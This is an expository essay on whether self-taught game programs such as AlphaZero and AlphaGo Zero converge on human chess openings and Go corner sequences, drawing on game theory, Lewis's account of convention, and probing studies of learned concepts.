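# Does Independent Learning Converge on Human Conventions, and What Does That Say About Learned Values?

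## What counts as a learner rediscovering a human practice?

An independent learner is a computer system that learns a task without human examples. People still choose its rules, goal and design, but it learns to do the task well by trying something, receiving a score, and changing its behaviour to score higher. In several board games such systems now play far better than any person, so researchers can use them to study whether people settled on their practices because the task left little choice, or could as easily have settled on others. If a machine that never saw people play ends up playing as they do, that is some evidence that the task left little choice.

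Programs that learn without human data have so far ended up close to human practice in some cases and far from it in others. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it found and frequently played all twelve of the openings most popular with human players. Facebook's program DORA learned the seven-player board game Diplomacy in much the same way. Diplomacy players need allies to make progress, and in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021), one copy of DORA scored below an equal share when it played with six copies of a strong program trained on human games. Neither program had human games to learn from, so the lack of human data cannot by itself explain why AlphaZero ended up close to human practice and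 DORA far from it.

### Degrees of independence

A learner can be more or less independent of human knowledge, as DeepMind's Go programs show. AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, began by training on thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals. Engineers also gave it a few hand-picked features of the position. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that had neither. It took only the black and white stones as input and started from completely random play. Three days later it beat the earlier version by 100 games to 0.

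AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver and colleagues list a good deal of human design that remained. The shape of the network matches the grid of the board. The program is given the exact rules and uses them to look ahead. Its input includes details such as whether a player may still castle (move king and rook together to shelter the king). The designers scaled the random noise in its play to the typical number of legal moves and scored overlong chess games as draws. They also chose the training settings, and later work on AlphaZero used those that had produced the strongest player.

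The rules of chess are also human inventions, and they have changed over time. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that medieval chess had no castling and much weaker queens and bishops. A program that learns to castle early has therefore rediscovered how people respond to a rule that people made.

Some learners start from human examples and then improve on their own, as AlphaGo did. Others learn from human data throughout. An image classifier learns from photographs that people took, sorted into categories that people chose, and a language model learns from text that people mostly wrote. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) caution that such networks may contain human-like concepts only because they were trained on human data. They studied AlphaZero because it learned without human data,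 which rules out that explanation.

### How self-play works

Self-play is training in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network that makes quick judgments and a search that checks them by looking ahead. Training runs in a loop:

1. The network takes a position and returns two things: a list **p** of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a number *v* between −1 and 1 that forecasts the result. At the start its parameters are random, so it rates all moves about equally and its forecasts are worthless.
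2. The search improves on this first guess. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play down a tree of possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good forecasts so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network forecasts the result from there and the search passes that forecast back up the tree. The number of visits to each candidate move yields a second list of probabilities, **π**.
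3. The program picks a move according to **π** and goes on playing both sides until the game ends. The rules then supply the outcome *z*: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity *l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖². The first term grows when the forecast misses the actual result. The second grows when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the parameters small.
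5. The updated network plays the next games.

The training loop improves play because looking ahead usually finds better moves than a first guess. Training pulls the first guess toward the search result, so the next search starts from a better guess. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. The same architecture worked for chess, shogi and Go, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls surprising.

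No term in the formula rewards AlphaZero for resembling people, so when a human opening appears in its games, something else must explain it. The first thing to examine is the structure of the choice.

### Forced solutions, equivalent options and conventions

Suppose two drivers approach each other at night on an unlit road, and each decides whether to switch on their headlights. You get 2 points if your own lights are on, because they show you the road, and 1 point if the other driver's lights are on, because they show you the other car. In each cell, your score comes first.

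| | Other driver: lights on | Other driver: lights off |
|---|---|---|
| **You: lights on** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **You: lights off** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

You gain 2 points by switching your lights on, whatever the other driver does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The table has only one, where both drivers have their lights on. Any learner that can tell a higher score from a lower one will end up there, with or without human examples. This is the simplest kind of forced solution, a practice that any good enough learner will find because the task makes it better than the alternatives. Few chess moves are dominant, since the best move usually depends on what the opponent does, but learners tend to settle on a move that holds up against every good reply for much the same reason.

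Now let the same drivers choose a side of the road.

| | Other driver: left | Other driver: right |
|---|---|---|
| **You: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equally good equilibria, and being more skilled doesn't help a learner choose between them. Two learners that train together will settle on one, but if they train separately and each picks a side by chance, they will disagree half the time, even though each plays perfectly with its own training partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use the same example in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* and point out that separately trained self-play agents are not guaranteed to break such ties in the same way.

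The side of the road is also a standard example in the work that most philosophers start from, David Lewis's *Convention* of 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his full definition, which in plain words runs as follows. A regularity in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation is a convention if:

- everyone follows it;
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
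- they all have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes;
- each wants everyone to follow it, provided that all but one at least already do;
- each would have wanted everyone to follow some other, incompatible regularity, had all but one at least been following that.

All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final version also allows for occasional exceptions.

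The last condition makes a convention arbitrary. Lewis requires only that the alternative be good enough for each person to go along with it if the others did, even if it is not quite as good. A convention enforced by penalties is still a convention. American police will stop a driver on the left, but if everyone else drove on the left, a sensible driver would too, even at the risk of being stopped.

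*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view, though philosophers have attacked nearly every part of it. Two of the objections matter for machines. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as an isolated society might believe its language to be the only possible one. For Burge, the arbitrariness lies in the situation and its history, not in what the participants believe. This makes his view easier to apply to machines, because it is far from clear that a game-playing network has beliefs about what other players believe. The core of Lewis's idea still applies to them, namely that a convention is a practice worth following because others follow it, where another would have served as well. Cailin O'Connor treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree and measures it by how likely a practice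 was to emerge. Researchers can rerun a program and count how often a practice emerges, which they usually can't do with human history.

By this standard most chess openings are not conventions, even though players speak of "conventional" play. Chess is a game of pure conflict, so if White departs from a sound line and suffers for it, Black gains exactly what White loses. Black therefore has no wish for White to conform, and the openings fail Lewis's fourth condition. The same goes for joseki, the standard sequences of moves in a corner of the Go board that players consider balanced for both sides. A player follows a joseki because departing from it tends to give the opponent an advantage, which the opponent would welcome.

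Two openings can still be equally good, and then chance may decide which one a player adopts. Such openings are equivalent options, meaning choices that work about equally well whatever others do. In a two-player game of pure conflict, a strategy from one equilibrium does just as well against a strategy from another, so two perfect players who had never met would lose nothing by having learned different openings. The two sides of the road are not equivalent options, because even perfect drivers would crash if they had learned different sides. Lewis excludes equivalent options from his coordination problems because nobody choosing between them needs to guess what anyone else will do.

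### Why learners agree, and how to find out

When two learners end up with the same practice, there are four possible explanations. The task may have forced it. The learners may share an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions to others that fit the data equally well. For instance, AlphaZero's networks process each small neighbourhood of the board in the same way, which Silver and colleagues say suits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The third possibility is shared ancestry, meaning common training data or copying, and the fourth is luck.

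Each explanation predicts something different when an experimenter changes one thing and trains again.

| Cause of the agreement | New random seed | Changed rules | Changed architecture | Human data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | stays | goes, if it depended on the old rule | stays | stays |
| Shared inductive bias | stays | may stay | may go | stays |
| Shared ancestry | stays | may stay | stays | goes |
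| Chance | varies | varies | varies | varies |

A random seed sets the parts of a training run that are left to chance, such as the network's starting parameters. Repeating the run with new seeds is the basic test of whether a result is due to chance. McGrath and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and looked at Black's reply to the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings. AlphaZero came to prefer a reply called the Berlin Defence in two of four runs, and in the other two it preferred a different standard move that chess theorists rate about as highly. Anyone who had seen only one run might have concluded that its preferred reply was the better move. Even four runs are few, because if two replies were exactly equal and each run chose between them at random, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that all four chose the reply people prefer.

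Changing a game's rules tests whether the task itself leads a learner to a practice. Tomašev and colleagues retrained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess, using the same settings each time, and the Berlin line disappeared in the variant without castling. That result alone would be weak evidence, because the preference for the Berlin varies from seed to seed. It is stronger here because White's main reply in the Berlin line is to castle, which the new rule forbids.

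There is less evidence on architecture. Silver and colleagues tried another way of encoding chess and shogi moves and got almost identical results, with slightly slower training. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced a network that had the Diplomacy map built into its architecture with one that did not, and the new network played better. Both comparisons concern playing strength, so they do not show whether the style of play also changed.

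The only direct way to test whether a learner got a practice from humans is to train it without human data. This is easy for a board game, where the rules can generate all the experience a learner needs, but much harder for a language model, which has little to learn from without human text.

### Means and ends

In all of these games, the goal was fixed before learning began. AlphaZero's designers supplied the outcome *z*, and the system learned how to get a good one. It did not acquire the goal of checkmate by watching people or by reasoning about what to value. An opening is a means to that goal. Driving on a particular side of the road is also a means to an end, although the choice of side is arbitrary.

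Chess variants show how closely learned play follows the stated goal. In ordinary chess, stalemate (a position where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move) is a draw. When Tomašev and colleagues counted it as a win for the side that forced it, 37.2% of AlphaZero's decisive games ended that way. That figure is somewhat inflated because AlphaZero tended to choose stalemate even when checkmate was also possible. In another variant, where players may capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen in a position it was already winning. Few people would do that, but AlphaZero's goal did not favour a quick or tidy win.

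Acquiring a goal is a different kind of learning. In AI safety, value learning means getting an AI system to acquire human values from evidence about people, such as their choices and judgments, instead of writing the values down. Such a system would have to infer its goal from that evidence, whereas AlphaZero's designers specified its goal.

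## Did self-taught chess programs find the openings that people play?

AlphaZero found the most common openings for itself, the twelve that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database. Silver and colleagues also started matches from each of these openings, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program at the time, in every match.

However, the test only checked whether AlphaZero played openings from a list of human ones, so a program that also played dozens of openings unknown to people would have passed. The same test gave a different result in shogi. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human shogi openings but rarely played the other, departing from it on the first move. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert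 and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of these results, quotes Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, as saying that some of AlphaZero's moves, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board, go against shogi theory. Two openings are too few for a firm comparison, but the difference may arise because chess leaves a strong player less choice than shogi does, or because people have explored chess more thoroughly.

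### From random moves to standard openings

McGrath and colleagues followed the process in more detail by saving copies of AlphaZero's network during a training run of a million steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the parameters. They looked at the probability that each copy gave to every possible first move. The two main first moves have long been 1. e4, which moves the pawn in front of White's king two squares, and 1. d4, which does the same with the pawn in front of the queen.

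For the first 25,000 steps the network rated all twenty possible first moves about equally. Then e4 and d4 pulled ahead within about 30,000 steps, with e4 taking only 10,000, or 1% of the run. Over the same period, four standard replies to e4 (the pawn moves c5, c6, e5 and e6) rose from 20% of the probability, the chance level for four moves out of twenty, to 80% by about step 60,000. After 1. e4 e5, the network briefly favoured another pawn move, 2. d4, then switched to the knight move 2. Nf3, the usual human choice.

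McGrath and colleagues suggest that the openings appeared when they did because the network had just learned roughly what the pieces are worth. A good opening gives a player a slightly better position, which is of little use to a player who then gives pieces away. The exact timing depends on the training settings, such as how often the newest network takes over generating games. Training had used up the initial stock of random games within 250 steps, so their running out does not explain the timing.

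### Narrowing and widening

AlphaZero began with every first move and narrowed its choice, while people seem to have gone the other way. McGrath and colleagues measured this with entropy, which says how spread out a set of choices is. If a player chooses move *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A player who always makes the same move has an entropy, *H*, of 0. One who chooses among twenty equally likely moves has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

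| First moves by White | Entropy in bits | Equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, first run | 2.76 | 6.8 |
| AlphaZero after training, second run | 2.81 | 7.0 |
| AlphaZero after training, third run | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| Recorded human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, late twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

Some of AlphaZero's entropy in this table comes from randomness added during training, so the table does not show that AlphaZero considers twice as many first moves playable as grandmasters do. Its designers wanted it to try moves it might otherwise have overlooked, so they mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities before each search. For the first thirty turns of a game (fifteen by each side), they also had the program draw its move at random, in proportion to how strongly the search favoured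 it. The network learns from the resulting games and searches, so it ends up giving some probability to every move, even poor ones. If a program put four-fifths of its probability on one first move and spread the remaining fifth evenly over all twenty, its entropy would be about 1.5 bits, even if the spread came only from added randomness. McGrath and colleagues warn for a similar reason against reading much into the preference for 1. d4 that AlphaZero developed late in training.

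The human figures also have problems. The earliest game in the database dates from 1475, and only 135 games survive from before 1800. The players already knew how to play, so the record includes nothing like AlphaZero's random beginnings. Early players could also copy one another, which may be part of why nearly all of them opened with 1. e4. McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear, and note that the human record pools many experts while AlphaZero's follows a single developing strategy. I would not conclude much from the opposite directions, because the two records begin so differently.

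### Two good answers to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez is the opening 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, in which White's bishop attacks the knight that protects Black's pawn on e5. Black has two main replies. In the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6, Black brings out the other knight and attacks White's pawn on e4. The more traditional 3...a6 pushes a pawn toward the bishop, so that White must decide whether to retreat it or take the knight. In McGrath and colleagues' four training runs, AlphaZero ended up with these probabilities:

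| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin Defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Each run came to prefer one reply strongly, but they did not all prefer the same one. If either the Berlin or 3...a6 were clearly better, all four runs should have preferred it. The runs did agree on the bishop move in the last column, which each gave about 1%. The two main replies are therefore good candidates for equivalent options, and any difference between them is too small for this kind of training to pick up reliably.

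Feedback within self-play probably explains why a program would put 93% on one of two equally good moves. The search favours moves that the network already rates as probable, and training then makes them more probable. A small early lead, perhaps from a few lucky games, can grow until the program almost never plays the other move. This fits with McGrath and colleagues' finding that the preference forms quickly and early in training.

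People took a long time to reach the same verdict, and for many years thought the Berlin slightly worse than 3...a6. That changed after Vladimir Kramnik, later one of McGrath's co-authors, prepared it for his match against Garry Kasparov in London in 2000. When DeepMind published a chart of the positions AlphaZero reached most often in training, the Berlin came first, and the chess site chess24 wrote that Kramnik seemed "to have stumbled on the Holy Grail of chess". Two of McGrath's four runs settled on 3...a6 instead, but chess24 had only the chart to go on.

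### Changing the rules

If openings follow from the rules of chess, then new rules should produce new openings. Tomašev and colleagues retrained AlphaZero under new rules and found several examples besides the disappearance of the Berlin in chess without castling. One variant forbids castling only for the first ten moves. In a game they reproduce, Black castles on move 11, as soon as the rule allows, and White castles immediately afterwards, so the rule had delayed castling without making it less useful.

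In another variant, pawns can never move two squares at once. Playing this variant, AlphaZero put a knight on a square at the edge of the board. In ordinary chess, White could respond by moving a pawn forward two squares to attack two knights. Here the pawn can't get there in one move, so the knight is safe. A human player would find the move strange only because of a habit learned from ordinary chess.

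Tomašev and colleagues also had AlphaZero begin games from several established openings, including the King's Gambit and the Dutch Defence, under each set of rules. The same opening could lead to very different results in different variants. So when people judge an opening good or bad, they are judging it under one set of rules.

The rules also seem to affect how many openings are playable. In Torpedo chess, where pawns may move two squares from anywhere on the board, White scored 54.0% in games with a minute per move, compared with 50.8% in ordinary chess. Across the variants, the more often games ended in a win for one side, the fewer openings AlphaZero tended to consider. That makes sense if small inaccuracies do more damage in some variants than in others. Where they do little damage, many openings will work about equally well, so the choice between them can depend more on chance.

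Some of the changes in AlphaZero's openings may still be due to chance. Castling on move 11 and the knight at the edge of the board are better evidence than a shift in percentages, because you can see how the rule led to each move.

### Did it also learn human concepts?

Chess players use general ideas to help them choose openings, such as that a queen is worth more than a rook or that an exposed king is in danger. AlphaZero could have found the same openings without these ideas. McGrath and colleagues used two methods to look for them in AlphaZero.

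The first was to try to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts. For piece values, they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one player had than the other. They then fitted the formula

*v̂* = tanh(**w** · **d** + *b*)

where **d** is the list of differences, *b* is a constant, and the weights **w** say how much each kind of piece counts. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of AlphaZero's own forecasts. Dividing each weight by the weight of a pawn gives the value of a piece in pawns. By 128,000 training steps these values had moved close to the ones that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight and bishop together are worth six. The result held across three training runs, which makes it much harder to put down to chance than the choice of the Berlin.

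McGrath and colleagues did the same with broader concepts from Stockfish 8, a version of the program that evaluates positions with formulas people wrote. Material (the total value of each side's pieces) and space began to help predict AlphaZero's evaluation after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to matter after 8,000 steps and became important only from about 32,000.

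Before seeing any of the other results, Kramnik came to a similar view by watching games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 had only a crude evaluation of material and lost all 100 games against the version from step 32,000. Kramnik thought the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. By step 128,000, AlphaZero was much better at predicting which attacks would work.

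The programs probably learned the value of material first because it is the easiest thing to learn from game results. Between two weak players, the one with more pieces left usually wins, while a safe king makes less difference until the opponent knows how to attack it. Human beginners also learn piece values early, although they usually have a teacher.

In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and colleagues say that AlphaZero seems to value material less than people do and will give up pieces early for a long-term advantage. This can still be consistent with the fitted piece values, which are averages over many positions. A program can value a queen at nine pawns on average and still give it up when the position offers enough in return.

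### What probes found

The second method used probes to look for the concepts inside the network. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a concept from the network's representation of a position, which is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it. AlphaZero's network has twenty successive layers, and each layer's activity is a list **z** of 16,384 numbers. For a concept such as king safety, the probe computes **w** · **z** + *b*, and training adjusts its weights to match Stockfish's score. A penalty on large weights limits the probe to a small part of the list. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested each probe on 30,000 others.

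The researchers included 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops or could capture the enemy queen. Many of the concepts were hard to read from the network at first but became much easier after about 32,000 steps, when the openings were also changing. From step 64,000 on, a probe halfway through the network could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The same probes did worse on the raw board and on an untrained network, so training must have made the information easier to read. A second training run gave very similar results.

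Some concepts, many of them about pawns, never became readable. Others became readable but were then harder to read in later layers. For example, Stockfish's scores for threats and material were easier to read from the early layers of a fully trained network than from the late ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use this information for an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or may encode it in a form that a simple probe doesn't detect.

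Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a larger network and drew a much stronger conclusion. Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% in a deep one. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". Accuracy also fell, often by around ten percentage points, when they tested the probes on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. They take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns instead of learning the concepts.

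I don't think the evidence supports that much. A concept may fade in later layers because the network has already used it, as McGrath and colleagues suggest. The Chess960 test used only 40 positions per concept, and a probe trained on ordinary chess may fail on unfamiliar positions even if the network still represents the concept. The network also didn't learn independently. It was trained on Stockfish's evaluations, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes, so any human concepts in it could have come from Stockfish.

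### What probes cannot show

A concept that a probe can read may play no part in choosing a move. McGrath and colleagues found an example in Stockfish's imbalance score, which concerns unequal combinations of pieces. A probe could read the score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and the score contributed almost nothing when they used it to predict AlphaZero's evaluation. The network apparently made little direct use of this information.

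A probe may also have found something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Researchers usually test for this by changing one thing and observing the effect, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from an attacker, removing the queen so that it can't be captured also puts the king in check. McGrath and colleagues considered altering the network's internal activity directly, but this could produce a pattern that never occurs in normal play, and the network might then behave in meaningless ways.

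Later researchers have tried it anyway, mostly on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses activation patching, which means running the network on a position and on an altered copy, moving part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes. If it does, that activity contributed to the choice of move. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that Leela's network had learned to look ahead without an outside search. Yet *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that learned habits can override look-ahead in a chess network, so looking ahead need not determine the move it plays.

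Probes can also find only the concepts that someone thought to look for, which is a more serious weakness for the question of convergence. McGrath and colleagues took their concepts from human chess and tested them on positions from human games. When they broke down the network's activity without a list of concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. So although probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero, it may also have many that have no human name.

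### Concepts that people did not have

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for those others. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it considered and rejected. If the chosen line was better because of some concept, there should be a direction in the network's activity that scores higher along the chosen line. They therefore looked for a list of weights **v**, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

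**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, where **z**⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and **z**⁻ its activity along a rejected one. When the chosen line worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice, and fewer than 2 in 100 passed both tests. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then made better moves in new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

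Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and went on to new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
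| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. This is weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts, because there were only four of them and no comparison group studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced already do that.

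The first round may be the better evidence that AlphaZero had found something new. In it, some of the best players in the world missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which several moves later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but had not combined the two in this way.

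Schut and colleagues suggest that people overlook such plans partly because they have firm expectations about which ideas belong in which positions. Another possible reason is that people play with a somewhat different aim. AlphaZero trained to find the best move against an opponent as strong as itself, whereas a grandmaster may prefer a move that causes trouble for a particular opponent who is short of time or tired.

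## Did self-taught Go programs find the corner sequences that people play?

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, found several of the corner sequences that professionals play. For a time it played one of them most often, then switched to a variation that was new to people. Professionals have since copied so much from Go programs that only their games from before 2016 can show what people found for themselves.

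### How professionals refined joseki

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Games usually start in the corners, where players need fewer stones to surround territory because the edges of the board already enclose two sides. In a typical joseki, or standard corner sequence, one player gets secure territory in the corner and the other gets a wall of stones facing the centre, which will help in later fights. Players call this advantage influence.

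A joseki, or standard corner sequence, should leave both players with the same chance of winning. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes how professionals improved these sequences over a very long time, eventually giving up any that repeated play showed to put one side at a disadvantage. They had no way to measure the balance, so they relied on results and on one another's judgment. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example of how much one opinion could matter. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of an opening. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it soon vanished from professional play.

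### What AlphaGo Zero played in the corners

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tracked corner sequences through a three-day training run of 4.9 million games. The program played five common human joseki. This is weak evidence of convergence, because the researchers recorded the first time each sequence occurred, and a program that plays millions of games with some randomness will play many sequences by chance. Also, none of the five ever exceeded a frequency of 0.4%.

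The sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often are more informative. After ten hours of training, its most common sequence began with a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone on the third line from both edges of a corner where the opponent already has a stone. Professionals often played this sequence too. AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation and played that more often.

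If the human sequence had been a forced solution, more training should not have displaced it. But the timeline comes from a single run, and in chess, separate runs of AlphaZero settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez. Without more runs, we can't tell whether the new variation was better or an equivalent option that this run happened to adopt.

AlphaGo Zero learned other parts of the game in a partly human order. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, much as beginners do, and by 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups could survive. But it mastered ladders, which are among the first things people learn, only much later in training. In a ladder, one player threatens capture on every move while the other extends a line of stones to escape. The line zigzags across the board until it reaches a friendly stone and is saved, or reaches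 the edge and is captured.

The reason may be that a person can skip the middle of a ladder, because the moves repeat and the person only needs to look along the diagonal to see what is at the end. AlphaGo Zero's search had to go through the moves one at a time, and each layer of its network combined information only from neighbouring points.

### Predicting what professionals would play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games, then tested both kinds of network on professional games. A prediction counted as correct if the network gave its highest probability to the professional's move. The last column gives the average squared error in predicting the winner, so lower is better.

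| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in forecasting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it at Go within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero was also better at forecasting the winner, according to the paper's table, although the paper's text states the opposite. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

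The gap in the table seems small for such a conclusion. A network trained without human games came within about five percentage points of one trained to imitate people at matching professional moves, and the larger version came within three. The imitating network was at a disadvantage because it learned from amateur games and was tested on professional ones. Agreement on half of all moves is also less impressive than it sounds, because many moves in Go are obvious replies to a threat. Still, the longer run with the larger network ended closer to professional play than the shorter run did, so these results show no sign that more training took AlphaGo Zero steadily further from human play.

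### The same move, described more or less finely

Whether a program has converged on human play depends on what counts as the same play, as the 3-3 invasion shows. In *Innovations of AlphaGo* (2017), Baker and Fan explain that players had long considered the textbook version unsuitable for the opening because it gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo played the invasion early anyway, but skipped some of the usual exchanges of moves, which left the corner unsettled and the opponent's wall weaker.

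The first stone of AlphaGo's invasion matched a human joseki, but its timing and the moves that followed departed from human practice. Whether AlphaGo played the human sequence therefore depends on which of these features are compared. This version of AlphaGo had learned from human games, so even the familiar first stone is not evidence of independent discovery.

The same issue helps explain why two studies of human games reached such different conclusions about the influence of machines. Choi and colleagues studied joseki, which they defined as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where a fight breaks out. They compared play in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first of the new Go programs that professionals could use themselves.

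The most popular pattern of the later period had almost never occurred before, but its share soon reached 18.7%. The four most popular patterns had together held a steady 8 to 13% for about fifteen years, and this rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also added up the squares of all the shares:

*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

where *s*ᵢ is the share of pattern *i*. If all patterns were equally popular, 1/*H* would be the number of patterns. *H* rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so professionals went from the equivalent of 200 equally popular patterns to the equivalent of 20.

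The strongest players changed the most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs recommend moves without explaining them, and it takes a very good player to work out the reasons and what to do next. The study had no comparison group of players without access to the programs. But the shares had been stable for so long before the release, and changed so quickly after it, that it is hard to think of another cause.

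Beheim looked at only the first two moves, in 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, and found a much smaller effect. To measure how far the mix of openings changed from one period to the next, Beheim used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*JSD* = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of opening *i* in the two periods, and *m*ᵢ is their average. The result is 0 if the mix of openings stays the same. It jumped in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. Moves three to five showed a similar brief jump. Beheim concludes that people and machines had converged on the same openings.

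The fall after 2018 doesn't by itself support that conclusion. The measure compares each year with the one before, so the measure would also jump once and fall back if every professional switched to new openings in 2018 and kept playing them. Beheim's better evidence is that the main families of openings after AlphaGo are the ones players had established during the twentieth century. This evidence is still indirect, because Beheim removed all games involving programs and so never compared human openings with machine openings. But professionals now study with these programs, and they would probably have dropped their usual first moves if the programs had rated them as mistakes.

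Both studies can be right, because the first two moves leave much less room for change than a sequence of eight. Ignoring symmetric duplicates, there are 16,902 ways to play those two moves, but eight of these cover 90% of recorded games. A longer sequence can depart from tradition at any point, so professionals could keep the old first moves and still play most of their corners differently.

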